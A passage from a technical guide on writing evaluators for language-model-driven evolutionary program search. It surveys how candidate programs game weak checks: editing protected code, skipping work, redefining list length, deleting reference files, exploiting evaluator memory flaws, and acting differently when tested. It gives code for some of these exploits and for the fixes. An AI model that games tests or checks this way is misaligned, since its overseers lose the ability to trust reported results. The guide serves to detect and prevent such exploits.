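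The cascade uses half the resources of scoring every candidate in full, which agrees with the estimate by Gideoni and colleagues for rescoring the top 20%. In general, if the short evaluation uses a fraction *a* of the resources of the full one, and a fraction *p* of the candidates go on to the second stage, the cascade uses *a* + *p* times the resources of scoring everything in full. Here that is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. If the short evaluation used 5% of the resources of the full one, it would be 0.25. The cascade saves nothing if *a* + *p* is 1 or more.

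Picking the top fifth is simple when all the candidates exist before the second stage begins. An evolutionary run produces them one after another, so the evaluator needs a threshold instead. The threshold has to rise as the candidates improve, or nearly all of them will soon qualify for the more demanding second-stage test.

The cascade may reject good candidates early, sometimes just by chance. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that a typical scaffold needs more than 60 rounds of the 30 questions before the standard deviation of its measured accuracy falls to half a percentage point. With three rounds, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 points, so a scaffold whose true accuracy is two points above the threshold would score below it almost one time in five.

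More short evaluations would reduce that error, but they wouldn't help a candidate whose advantage appears only in the full test. A simple sorting method can beat a sophisticated one on lists of ten items and be far slower on lists of a million. If the first stage uses only short lists, it will reject the better method every time. Similarly, a program designed to search for 1,000 seconds may look poor after ten. There seems to be little direct research on how often cascades reject such candidates, although in the IBM runs the ranking of the three systems settled only late in the search.

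Running the full test on a few randomly chosen rejects is an inexpensive way to check the first stage. In the example above, testing five would add 50 dollars. If any reject scores as well as the candidates that passed, the first stage is probably too short or measures the wrong thing.

### Judging before and after the search

Since people can't score the candidates during the search, they have to decide beforehand what counts as a good module, write that into the evaluator, and then judge after the search whether the winner is good enough to use. Dmitrii Batkovich of JetBrains, which makes programming tools and uses AlphaEvolve, describes a similar division of labour, in which engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

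People rarely specify an evaluator correctly on the first attempt. The 11 mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* created more than 2,300 experiments in three months, an average of over 200 each. They often ran a short experiment, examined the results, corrected the specification and started again before running a search that would take several days. The interface also let them test the evaluator on a program and inspect the scores and pictures before the search began. An hour spent testing and correcting the evaluator is usually more useful than an hour spent reading candidates, because the evaluator applies each correction to every candidate that follows.

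A reviewer has much less to read if they wait until the run ends. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues examined, the winner's lineage was typically only four edits long for programming-contest problems and six for mathematical ones, because most of the 100 iterations went into branches that did not lead to the winner. At ten minutes per edit, six edits take an hour to read, though a long program may take much longer.

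If a difficult requirement is left for this final review and the winner fails it, the runners-up may well fail it too, and the money will already have been spent. Anything a machine can check at a reasonable price therefore belongs in the evaluator. The final review can then focus on matters that are hard to score, such as whether the people who will maintain the module can understand it.

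## Writing the automatic evaluator

An evaluator can follow the three stages of the cascade, which Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* calls validation, verification and evaluation. Validation checks whether a candidate may run, verification checks whether its output is correct, and evaluation measures how well it performs. This order saves computing time and prevents a program from getting a good speed score by skipping the work.

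### Whether the code may run

The candidates run on the user's own equipment, which can be anything from a laptop to a supercomputer, according to InfoQ (2026), so a candidate that deletes files deletes the user's files. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends parsing the code before running it and refusing any candidate that uses names such as `os`, `sys`, `eval` or `exec`, which can reach the operating system or execute text as code. Candidates that pass this check must still run in isolation, with a time limit and no access to the scoring code. The evaluator should also refuse code that works but breaks a company's rules, for example by depending on a library the company does not allow.

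The evaluator should also compare everything outside the editable block with the original, because not every system enforces the markers around the block. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve to evolve a rule for choosing which parts of a long text a language model keeps in memory when there isn't room for all of them. The best program at iteration 1073 scored 90.7. At iteration 1264, a new one scored 95.6, the same as a model that keeps everything. An edit outside the markers had removed five characters, `[-k:]`, that cut the list down to the permitted size, so the program kept everything too. OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not mention the markers, and its editing code did not enforce them.

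In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that exploits were more frequent when the model rewrote whole files than when it sent edits. In one rewrite, the model deleted the variable that held a memory limit. The program then caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit. They recommend starting with edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety.

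The score for failing this tier has to be lower than any score a working program can get. Suppose the failing score is −100,000, one of Google's examples, and the fitness is minus the delay in microseconds. A working program with a 0.2-second delay would score −200,000 and rank below a program that crashed.

### Whether the output is correct

The checks that take the least work test the output's size and form. In two earlier runs of the memory study, the same five characters had disappeared from code inside the editable block, and both programs scored about 95.6. The researchers added one line to the evaluator, requiring the number of parts kept to equal the permitted number. They also repaired the two programs, which then scored 68.2 and 27.0 on the full benchmark. Later versions of the evaluator also check that no part appears twice and that every part exists.

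The evaluator should calculate every quantity itself instead of accepting numbers from the candidate. *Vulcan* (2025) describes a search for better cache-management rules in which each candidate had to declare how much extra memory it used. The language model consistently understated this amount, which accounted for part of an apparent improvement of 3 to 5.1%. In the data-transfer task that Oved and colleagues used, the simulator took the price of each connection from the candidate's plan instead of from the network in the task, so some plans cost a fraction of what they should have.

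### When nobody knows the right answer

An output can have the right size and still be wrong, but an oracle, which decides whether an output is correct, is hard to build when nobody knows the right answers in advance. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates this difficulty, called the oracle problem, with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. The function correctly returns false for 1900, but the evaluator can confirm this only if it has a source for the correct answer.

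Waiting for a crash is not enough. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) points out that this kind of oracle can miss errors that cause no visible failure. The following candidate never crashes, and it is right for 397 years in every 400:

```python
def candidate(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Differential testing compares the candidate with another program that does the same job. Python's standard library contains one:

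```python
import calendar, random

years = [random.randint(1600, 9999) for _ in range(1000)]

for y in years:
    assert candidate(y) == calendar.isleap(y)
```

Testing a thousand random years almost certainly exposes the mistake, because several of them will be like 1900. With only a hundred, the wrong program would pass 47% of the time, so it is better to add the difficult cases by hand, here 1900, 2000 and 2100.

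The reference program can be slow, but it must be correct and independent. Mughal and Bilal rank a separately developed reference above agreement between several programs from the same language model, because those programs may make the same mistake.

Property-based testing needs no second program. The user states something that must be true of every correct output, and the computer tries to break it with many generated inputs. For example, every leap year must be divisible by 4:

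```python
for y in years:
    assert not candidate(y) or y % 4 == 0
```

The wrong program passes, because 1900 is divisible by 4. So does a program that always returns false, since it never names a leap year that could break the rule. A stronger property is that any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97 leap years:

```python
assert sum(candidate(y) for y in range(2000, 2400)) == 97
```

The wrong program counts 100 and fails, and the one that always returns false counts 0.

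Metamorphic testing compares the candidate's outputs for related inputs. The calendar repeats every 400 years, so adding 400 to the year must not change the answer:

```python
for y in years:
    assert candidate(y) == candidate(y + 400)
```

This exposes a program that stores the answers for recent years, but the divisible-by-4 program passes again. Even all the property and metamorphic checks together would miss a program that treats 2000 as an ordinary year and 2300 as a leap year, and repeats this every 400 years. Only a formal proof can cover every input. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) describes differential and metamorphic testing as partial oracles, which can check some of a program's behaviour automatically.

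The right evaluation method depends on how many correct answers a task has. A leap-year function has one correct answer per year, so comparing its output with a reference works well. A scheduler can put a hundred jobs in a huge number of acceptable orders, and a comparison would reject all of them except the reference's. The evaluator can instead check that the schedule obeys the rules and then measure how long it takes, without knowing the best order.

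### Combining several measurements

The third tier measures performance, often in more than one way. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* recommends starting with one objective if possible. Otherwise, it recommends dividing each measurement by the starting program's value and taking a weighted sum of the results.

Suppose the starting program has an accuracy of 0.80 and a delay of 200 milliseconds, and a candidate has 0.88 and 210. Subtracting the delay from the accuracy gives −199.20 for the starting program and −209.12 for the candidate, so the candidate scores lower despite its better accuracy, because the delay values are so much larger. Dividing each value by the starting program's value first gives the candidate 1.10 for accuracy and 1.05 for delay. Its score is then 0.05, compared with 0 for the starting program, so the candidate wins.

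Dividing puts the measurements on the same scale, but someone still has to decide how much each one matters. With equal weights in the example, a 10% gain in accuracy offsets a 10% longer delay. Cheng and colleagues found this choice difficult when they evolved a module that spreads the parts of a large language model, called experts, over several processors. They gave equal weight to how evenly it spread the load and how fast it ran. The best program was 13 times as fast as the strongest existing one but spread the load no better. A weighted sum allows this because improving the easier measurement counts as much as improving the harder one.

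A secondary measurement can also serve as a tie-breaker. If the programs play games, many candidates will win the same number of matches. Google's solution is to score each candidate as matches won + *w* × (points scored / points possible), with *w* below 1. The second term is then always less than 1, so extra points can't make up for a lost match.

The score determines which candidates survive, but the model can also use more detailed results when it writes the next one. Cheng and colleagues tested this on a scheduler that uses cheap cloud servers that may shut down at any time. The search reduced costs by 7.7% when the model received only the overall cost as feedback, by 13.0% when it also received the five worst cases, and by 10.2% when it received full details of every case. They suggest that too much detail leads to overfitting.

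### How large a penalty has to be

A constraint often enters the fitness as a penalty:

Objective = Score − *w* · Penalty

Suppose a module assigns jobs to servers. Its score is the number of jobs it finishes per minute, its penalty is the number of servers it overloads, and the evaluator subtracts *w* times the penalty from the score. One candidate finishes 100 jobs and overloads no servers, while another finishes 112 and overloads three. The second gains 4 jobs per overloaded server, so it ranks higher whenever *w* is below 4.

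| *w* | No overloaded servers | Three overloaded servers | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 106 | Rule-breaker |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | Tie |
| 5 | 100 | 97 | Rule-keeper |

A weight of 5 is enough for these two candidates but may not be for the next. If another candidate gains 9 jobs by overloading a single server, *w* has to be above 9. To be safe against every candidate, the weight has to satisfy

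*w* > (highest possible score − score of a valid program) / smallest possible penalty above zero

If no program can finish more than 150 jobs per minute and a valid one already finishes 100, a weight above 50 per overloaded server keeps invalid programs from outscoring the valid one. The weight has to be much larger when the penalty is the share of servers that are overloaded. With 200 servers, one overloaded server adds a penalty of only 0.005, so the weight must be above 10,000. No fixed weight is large enough if the score has no upper limit.

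Google Cloud advises raising the weight substantially and, if the violations continue, telling the model that such solutions are invalid regardless of score. The instruction may reduce violations, but if the formula still rewards them, the search will keep any that appear.

### Partial credit and rejection

Google Cloud recommends giving a program that passes four of five tests a score of 0.8 instead of discarding it, and prefers soft penalties even for hard constraints, so that the search can identify which failing programs are closest to working. Cheng and colleagues found useful ideas in failed programs. One candidate exceeded the 600-second time limit, but a repaired version finished in 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run.

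However, the share of tests passed can be misleading. A leap-year function that always returns false is right for 303 of every 400 years, so it would score 76%. It is also very fast, so it could beat a correct program if the fitness function also rewarded speed. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if an inflated score dominates the choice of parents, the same trick spreads through the population and the rest of the search becomes useless.

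The two can be combined by placing every failing program below every correct one:

```python
def fitness(passed, total, performance):
    if passed < total:
        return passed / total - 1    # from -1 to just below 0
    return performance               # must be 0 or more
```

A program that passes four of five tests now scores −0.2, and one that passes none scores −1. The search can still rank one above the other, but a failing program can't outscore a correct one by being faster. If performance is measured as a delay, 1 / (1 + delay) turns it into a positive number that rises as the delay falls.

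This doesn't solve the problem completely, because the function that always returns false may still be the best candidate and supply most of the parents until the first correct program appears. Partial credit therefore suits programs that attempt the whole task and get some of it wrong. If a program leaves out part of the task or changes protected code, the evaluator should reject it.

A rejected candidate also has to stay out of the archive. In MAP-Elites, even a program with a terrible score can occupy an empty cell and later become a parent. According to Cheng and colleagues, ShinkaEvolve uses only correct programs as parents, but OpenEvolve has no such rule. OpenEvolve users may therefore have to add one.

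### Fixed and fresh random seeds

Many evaluators generate their test cases at random, using a seed that always produces the same cases. Google Cloud recommends fixed seeds, which make scores repeatable and put every candidate through the same test. However, the search can then fit those cases too closely. In Google Cloud's route-planning exercise, the score is the average length of tours through five fixed sets of 50 cities. A program that only stored a good tour for each set would score well but couldn't plan a tour for a new set.

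Fresh seeds prevent this kind of memorising but add random variation to the scores. Suppose a child is truly 20 points better than its parent, and scores vary between test cases with a standard deviation of 50. If each program gets its own random case, the better child scores lower 39% of the time. Averaging 25 cases for each reduces this to 8% but takes 25 times as many runs. If both programs run on the same cases, much of the variation cancels out, because an easy case raises both scores.

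Noisy scores can slow a search considerably. Cheng and colleagues evolved a module for controlling network traffic, in a simulation whose results varied slightly from run to run. One of their three systems rejected 89 to 97% of new candidates, which they blame on noisy comparisons. They recommend scoring each candidate several times and using the median, so that one lucky result has little effect.

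A reasonable compromise is to give all candidates the same fairly large set of cases and replace the set from time to time. The evaluator must rescore the archive after every change, or old programs will keep scores from an easier set. With 40 programs in the archive and a new set every 200 candidates, rescoring adds 20% to the number of evaluations. Some cases should be held out of the search to test the winner.

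### The scheduler that skipped 297 transactions

The fivefold lead that vanished when Oved and colleagues checked the winning programs came from a gap in one evaluator. The task was to schedule database transactions, such as payments between accounts. Two transactions that use the same account may have to wait for each other, so a good order reduces the makespan, the total time needed to finish them all. The evaluator simulated each schedule and calculated

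score = 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan)

Each candidate had to schedule three workloads of 100 transactions, and its score was 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan). Oved and colleagues compared three systems, including EvoX and AdaEvolve. EvoX's best program scheduled all 300 transactions with a makespan of 227 and scored 4,386. AdaEvolve's best program had a makespan of 46 and scored 21,277, but it scheduled only one transaction from each workload and left out the other 297.

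The formula equates a short makespan with good throughput, which is correct only if the amount of work stays the same. The apparent winner, AdaEvolve's program, took about 15 units of time per completed transaction, about 20 times as long as EvoX's 0.76.

The evaluator did have a validity check, called `validate_schedule`, but it only tested whether the schedule was a permutation of the transactions it contained. In effect, it did this:

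```python
def validate_schedule(schedule):
    return len(set(schedule)) == len(schedule)
```

A schedule with one transaction contains no repeats, so it passes. An empty schedule passes too. The missing check compares the schedule with the workload:

```python
def covers_workload(schedule, n):
    return sorted(schedule) == list(range(n))
```

Here `n` is the number of transactions in the workload, numbered from 0. It must come from the workload, because a check that used the length of the candidate's own schedule would have the same gap. The new scoring function refuses any program that leaves something out:

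```python
def score(schedules, n, makespan):
    if not all(covers_workload(s, n) for s in schedules):
        return float("-inf")
    return 1_000_000 / (1 + makespan)
```

| System | Transactions completed | Makespan | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 of 300 | 227 | 4,386 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | About 255 of 300 | About 200 | 4,973 | Rejected |
| AdaEvolve | 3 of 300 | 46 | 21,277 | Rejected |

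OpenEvolve's program is more worrying because its score of 4,973 looks like ordinary progress, whereas a score of 21,277 looks suspicious at once. It completed two workloads and dropped about 45 transactions from the third, and it scored only 13% above the correct program.

A penalty would have been a poor substitute for the coverage check. If the penalty were the share of transactions missing multiplied by a weight, any weight above about 17,100 would put AdaEvolve's program, which is missing 99% of transactions, below EvoX's. A weight of 20,000 would lower its score to 1,477. But an empty schedule with a makespan of 0 would score 1,000,000 before that penalty and 980,000 after it. The weight would have to be above 995,614 to put the empty schedule below EvoX's program.

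A metamorphic test, which checks how the output changes when the input changes, could have exposed AdaEvolve's program even if nobody had thought to check that every transaction was scheduled. Doubling the workload should normally lengthen the makespan, but if a program always schedules only one transaction, the makespan would stay about the same.

A single run of the search would probably not have revealed the problem. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with this exploit, so a set of three runs would have had about a 14% chance of including one of them. But once the exploit appeared, it spread, and in the worst run the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used this same exploit. More than a third of all candidates in that run had its score. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that completed every transaction, AdaEvolve's lead over independent sampling fell from 406% to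 2%.

The task comes from a benchmark in *Barbarians at the Gate* by Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), who argue that such problems suit automatic search because their solutions are easy to verify. One of their examples is checking whether a load balancer schedules every task. The same check for transactions takes one line, but nobody had written it.

### Testing the evaluator before the search

An evaluator is a program and needs tests of its own. The most useful ones are deliberately bad candidates, which take minutes to write. For the transaction task, they could be these:

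| Bad candidate | What the evaluator must do |
|---|---|
| Returns an empty schedule | Reject it, even though its makespan is 0 |
| Returns 99 of 100 transactions | Reject it, however small the omission |
| Returns the same transaction 100 times | Reject it, although the length is right |
| Includes a transaction that does not exist | Reject it without crashing |
| Reports a makespan of 0 | Ignore the report and measure the makespan |
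| Returns stored schedules for the known workloads | Give it no advantage on new workloads |
| Changes the simulator or another protected file | Reject it before running it |
| Runs forever | Stop it at the time limit and continue |

The rest of the checklist is:

1. Score the starting program several times. If the scores differ, find out why, or use enough test cases to make the difference small.
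2. Score a program that is known to be better and one that is known to be worse. The evaluator should rank them correctly.
3. Run each program twice on the same input and compare the outputs, to catch programs that rely on lucky random choices. A program with a legitimate use for randomness should receive its seed from the evaluator.
4. Make the scoring code produce "not a number", for example by subtracting infinity from infinity. The evaluator must treat this as a failure. In Python, every ordering comparison with such a value is false, so a rule that removes scores below the incumbent's will not remove it.
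5. Flag programs that finish suspiciously fast. They may have stored the answers, but they may also be good, so someone should read them before rejecting them.
6. Confirm that no rejected program can enter the archive or become a parent.
7. Store how much of the task each candidate completed. Oved and colleagues had to run programs again to recover this figure, and one extra number per candidate would have saved the work.
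8. Run a short search and read the best program. If it has found a new exploit, fix the evaluator, add the exploit to the bad candidates and test them all again.

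## How wrong and unsafe programs pass weak checks

Several of the deliberately bad candidates above resemble programs that real searches have produced. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected first-hand accounts of such cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They think the most common surprise in the field is probably that researchers select for something other than what they intended. Language models can produce more inventive exploits than random mutation did, but many of these exploits still depend on the same few gaps in the evaluator.

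### Useless outputs that meet the test

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg, the early repair system, on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. The scheduler that skipped 297 transactions passed for much the same reason, since neither evaluator checked that the output was complete. The sorting tests should also have checked that the output contained exactly the same numbers as the input, including repeats.

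A resource limit can have a similar gap. In another GenProg project, the evaluator limited processor time to stop programs that never finish. Some candidates then slept forever, which uses no processor time. A limit on elapsed time stops these as well.

Sometimes a specification omits a requirement because experts find it too obvious to write down. One evolutionary search designed a lens system that performed twice as well as designs an earlier study had considered probably optimal. One of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, which the formal requirements allowed.

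The order of the test cases can also reveal the answers. In one experiment, neural networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The two always alternated, so a network could do well by eating every second object. The researchers became suspicious because the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

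### Candidates that can reach the answers

Comparing outputs with a reference is useless if candidates can tamper with the reference. In one GenProg experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with a target stored in a text file. After several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores, but the researchers read the programs and found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the target files, and the evaluator gave full marks when the files were missing, so candidates that hadn't touched the files got perfect scores too. To prevent this, the evaluator should keep its reference files where candidates can't change or delete them, and stop the run if a file disappears.

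A candidate can also interfere with the program that runs the tests. When researchers used GenProg to repair the PHP interpreter, the test script was itself written in PHP and ran on the interpreter GenProg had just modified. A badly broken interpreter could crash the script and still have its patch accepted, because GenProg checked only a part of the exit code that is zero both after a success and after certain crashes. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, reran the tests properly and found that only 29 of the 167 accepted PHP patches passed them.

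Georgiev and colleagues found a different kind of leak when they used AlphaEvolve to evolve a program that identifies hidden mathematical functions. The program earned 1,000 points for each correct guess, lost 1 point each time it looked up the function's value at a chosen place, and lost 10 each time it asked a language model a simple question about the function. The researchers gave this model the function and instructed it not to reveal it. Testing one candidate program took hundreds of questions, so they used a very cheap model. When a program asked in a certain way whether the function was periodic, the model sometimes repeated the whole formula. The best programs simply triggered this leak as quickly as possible.

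The researchers then treated any reply other than "yes" or "no" as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the cheap model often gave wrong answers, especially about complicated functions. The evolved programs beat those that could not ask questions, but were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

### Errors in the evaluator's arithmetic

Many evaluators approximate a quantity they can't calculate exactly, and a search can favour candidates for which the approximation is wrong. Suppose an evaluator estimates the area under a curve from its height at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The curve sin²(10πx) is zero at all eleven points, so the estimated area is zero, but the true area is 0.5. If the score is some quantity divided by the estimated area, the curve gets an enormous score.

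In the first task Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a very irregular one that exploited the numerical integration to get an impossibly high score. They would now allow only functions made of steps of a fixed width, whose exact areas can be computed with simple sums.

Another task was to find how few triangles a network can contain if it has a given share of all possible links. Each candidate supplied 100 networks, which the evaluator plotted as points and joined with straight lines. A smaller area under the lines earned a better score. However, a straight line between two possible networks can pass through combinations of links and triangles that no network can have. AlphaEvolve placed the points to exploit this, and the area fell below the proven minimum.

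The error was obvious because the researchers knew the minimum. They replaced the straight lines with a bound that follows from a known inequality and never drops below the true curve, and the search then converged on the right answer. More generally, if an evaluator has to approximate, its errors should only be able to make a candidate look worse.

Rounding errors need similar care. One problem asks for seven infinitely long cylinders of equal width that all touch one another. Two nearly parallel cylinders might seem to touch extremely far away, where small errors in their angles have large effects, so Georgiev and colleagues required every contact to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100. In the sphere problem mentioned earlier, they accepted tiny overlaps only if the total was small enough to prove that an exact arrangement exists nearby.

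Exact arithmetic avoids rounding errors but is slower. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared an evaluator that used ordinary rounded numbers with one that used exact fractions. A cascade could use the first to screen all candidates and the second to check any that might replace the current best.

Very large numbers can cause a different error. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The programs applied so much force that the number was too large to store and overflowed to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. An evaluator should reject any calculation that overflows.

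### Unexpected types, timing and memory

A candidate can also return an object that behaves differently from what the evaluator expects. One mathematician in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. A simple version in Python looks like this:

```python
class LongList(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1000
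```

If the score is the length of the list, a candidate can score 1,000 with a single element by returning `LongList([1])`, where `LongList` is a subclass of `list` that redefines length. The usual check, `isinstance(output, list)`, accepts subclasses of `list`, but the stricter `type(output) is list` rejects them. Running the candidate in a separate process and having it return its answer as plain text is safer still, because the evaluator can then build its own list from the text, and the candidate's definition of length has no effect.

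A search for faster programs is especially likely to exploit timing and memory errors in the evaluator. In February 2025, the company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs for graphics processors. The company reported that many were 10 to 100 times as fast as standard versions. Outside users ran some of the code and did not see these gains. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluator, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. It strengthened the evaluator and began revising its results.

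A candidate program that does nothing, and so runs very fast, can pass if the evaluator runs the reference program first and then gives the candidate the same memory for its output, because the correct answer is still there. The evaluator can prevent this by filling the output memory with invalid values before each run. It also has to wait for the graphics processor to finish before it stops the timer, because otherwise it may measure only how long it took to submit the work.

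### What program repair has measured

These cases show how exploits work but not how common they are. The best evidence of their frequency comes from program repair, because researchers could compare the generated patches with repairs written by people.

GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in real C programs. Two related systems, RSRepair and AE, had similarly impressive results. Qi and colleagues reran the tests on all three systems' patches and then examined the patches that passed:

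| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported as repaired | 55 of 105 | 24 of 24 | 54 of 105 |
| Bugs with a patch that really passed the tests | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Bugs with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Passing patches that only removed behaviour | 104 of 110 | 37 of 44 | 22 of 27 |

(The 105 "bugs" include 36 deliberate changes to what a program does, which the researchers counted as bugs for simplicity.)

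Most of the fall from the first row to the second came from faulty test scripts. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only whether the program reported a normal exit, not whether the image was right. GenProg's developers apparently took these scripts from libtiff's developers. Of the 155 libtiff patches that GenProg accepted, 137 gave wrong outputs on the tests.

The drop from the second row to the third has a different cause. Often, only one test used the faulty feature, and the patch made that test pass by removing the code it exercised. Afterward, the feature no longer worked properly or was gone.

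Qi and colleagues also built a system called Kali that could only remove behaviour, by deleting code, forcing a condition to be always true or always false, or making a function return early. Kali found passing patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, so it did at least as well as each of the three more complicated systems. A crude baseline like this is an easy way to test an evaluator, because if deleting code often earns a high score, the tests are too weak.

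An earlier study had asked programmers to work with some of GenProg's patches and found them at least as easy to maintain as patches written by people. Nothing indicates that any of the programmers noticed that the patches were wrong. Qi and colleagues point out that the maintainability result is less surprising if most of the patches just delete something.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues measured how often repairs break behaviour that the tests don't cover. They used 998 faulty programs that students had written for six small assignments, each with two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one set from the assignment's requirements, and a program generated most of the other to exercise every branch of a correct solution. The researchers repaired the programs with one set and judged the results with the other.

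GenProg and RSRepair were unlikely to increase the share of independent tests that a program passed. If a program already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them, and RSRepair often made such programs worse. Repairs were better when the tests covered more of the code, and better with the instructor's tests than with generated ones. Shortening the patches did not help. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, and the tools did no worse than the students.

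The assignments needed only 13 to 24 lines of code, so the exact results may not apply to large software. The tools also had little material to work with, because GenProg could only delete code or copy it from elsewhere in the same program. Language models can write new code that suits the program's purpose, so they should produce correct repairs more often. But if the tests don't check for a feature, a patch that deletes it will still pass, even if a language model wrote the patch.

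### How a passing program can do harm

Safety checks are especially vulnerable because they matter only for unusual inputs. Suppose an image reader should refuse images with more than a million pixels, but someone has typed the limit incorrectly:

```python
if width * height > 1_000:    # should be 1_000_000
    raise ValueError("image too large")
```

A test with an ordinary image of 50 × 50 pixels fails because its 2,500 pixels exceed the limit. Correcting the limit makes the test pass, and so does deleting the check. Both repairs get the same score unless another test contains an image that the reader must reject.

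Qi and colleagues found patches like this in widely used software. In libtiff, the faulty code was a check that should have prevented a number from overflowing. The patches removed the check and brought back a security hole from an earlier version, through which a remote attacker could run code of their choice. They also found several other kinds of damage:

| What the patch removed | Effect | A test that could reveal it |
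|---|---|---|
| Part of a normal feature | The program fails at everyday tasks, such as decompressing a file | Several ordinary uses of every feature |
| Code that sets starting values | The program works only if memory happens to contain suitable values | The same test with different values left in memory |
| Code that releases memory | Memory use keeps growing, perhaps until the program crashes | A long run that records memory use |
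| A check on configuration settings | The web server starts even if it does not recognise a setting | A file with an invalid setting |

Some of these changes can be useful in an emergency. A server that starts despite an unknown setting may be better than one that stays off, and programmers sometimes work around difficult memory errors by not releasing the memory. But whoever runs the software should decide whether to accept such a change. If the unknown setting is a misspelt security option, the server may start without the protection its owner thinks is on.

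A module can also work exactly as its score requires and still damage the programs around it. In a 1997 university course, students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved player often won by making a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss. The move was legal, but the other programs worked only if the board stayed reasonably small.

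The evaluator has to check more than the candidate's output. It can compare the files before and after a run, record how much memory and network traffic the candidate uses, and run the tests of neighbouring modules with the candidate installed. It should also test every safety check in the starting program with at least one input that the module must refuse.

### Whether fixing each gap is enough

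An obvious reply is that researchers can close each gap once they find it. This often works. According to Lehman and colleagues, all the GenProg exploits they describe eventually gave way to properly repaired programs after the researchers changed the fitness function or banned certain behaviour. The same happened in several searches that evolved simulated creatures and robots:

| Goal | What scored well | Correction |
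|---|---|---|
| Move quickly over land | Tall bodies that simply fell over | Let each body settle before measuring its speed |
| Swim quickly | Rapid twitches that exploited errors in the simulated physics | Fix the simulation |
| Move a soft robot across the ground | Tiny bodies that sank into the ground and bounced out | Require larger bodies and simulate contact more accurately |
| Get past a wall in a video game | A wiggle that let robots walk up the wall | Block the wiggle |

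Charles Ofria wanted to study digital organisms that copy themselves, without letting them evolve to copy faster. After every mutation, the system measured the organism's copying speed in a separate test environment and removed the organism if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds still rose, because the test always used the same inputs and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

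Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but some organisms began performing the tasks that sped up their copying only part of the time. An organism that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and it could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria solved this by tracking copying speeds along each lineage in the normal environment and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors. Because he measured them there, organisms could no longer benefit from behaving differently in a test.

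William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a well-tested model of the forces between them. The lowest-energy arrangement the search found put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, but the next result broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration without a solution. The model was presumably accurate for the arrangements physicists normally study, but the search could leave that range, where the model might have any number of other errors.

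Better tests also can't produce a correct program if the search is unable to find one. Qi and colleagues corrected GenProg's test scripts, added tests that exposed its wrong patches and ran it again. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After the researchers added two more tests, it produced none. There are two likely reasons. GenProg could rarely build the correct repair from the code available to it, and most bugs had only one failing test, so the score didn't reflect whether a candidate was getting closer. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports a similar result for 224 bugs in Java programs. Automatically generated tests changed which patches the tools produced but did not turn wrong patches into correct ones.

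Above all, somebody has to notice the exploit. Exploits are easiest to notice when a score beats a proven limit or nearly every candidate suddenly becomes perfect. GenProg's wrong repairs had no such obvious sign. Qi and colleagues analyzed the patches three years after the 2012 results, although other researchers had used and studied them in the meantime. They could do this only because GenProg's developers had published both the patches and the test system. They also repeatedly asked for the patches from another system, PAR, but could not get them.

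The AlphaEvolve interface in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* includes an AI reviewer that checks an evaluator for known exploits before the search begins. The reviewer caught many common problems, but new exploits still appeared often, and users had to work hard to close the gaps.

A surprising result may also come from a mistake by the researchers instead of an exploit. In a problem about polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues expected AlphaEvolve to confirm their prediction of which values satisfy a certain inequality, but it could not rule out all the values they expected. When they examined its polynomials, they realised that they had overlooked the problem's condition that the roots must add up to zero. They corrected the prediction, and another mathematician later proved the new inequalities.

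## How far selection inflates a score

A winning score can be too high even if the evaluator has no gaps and no candidate exploits it. Most scores contain some luck, and a search keeps the candidate that scores highest, so it tends to keep a lucky one. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that choosing the maximum is enough to cause this bias, even when every individual score is right on average.

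### The best of many noisy scores

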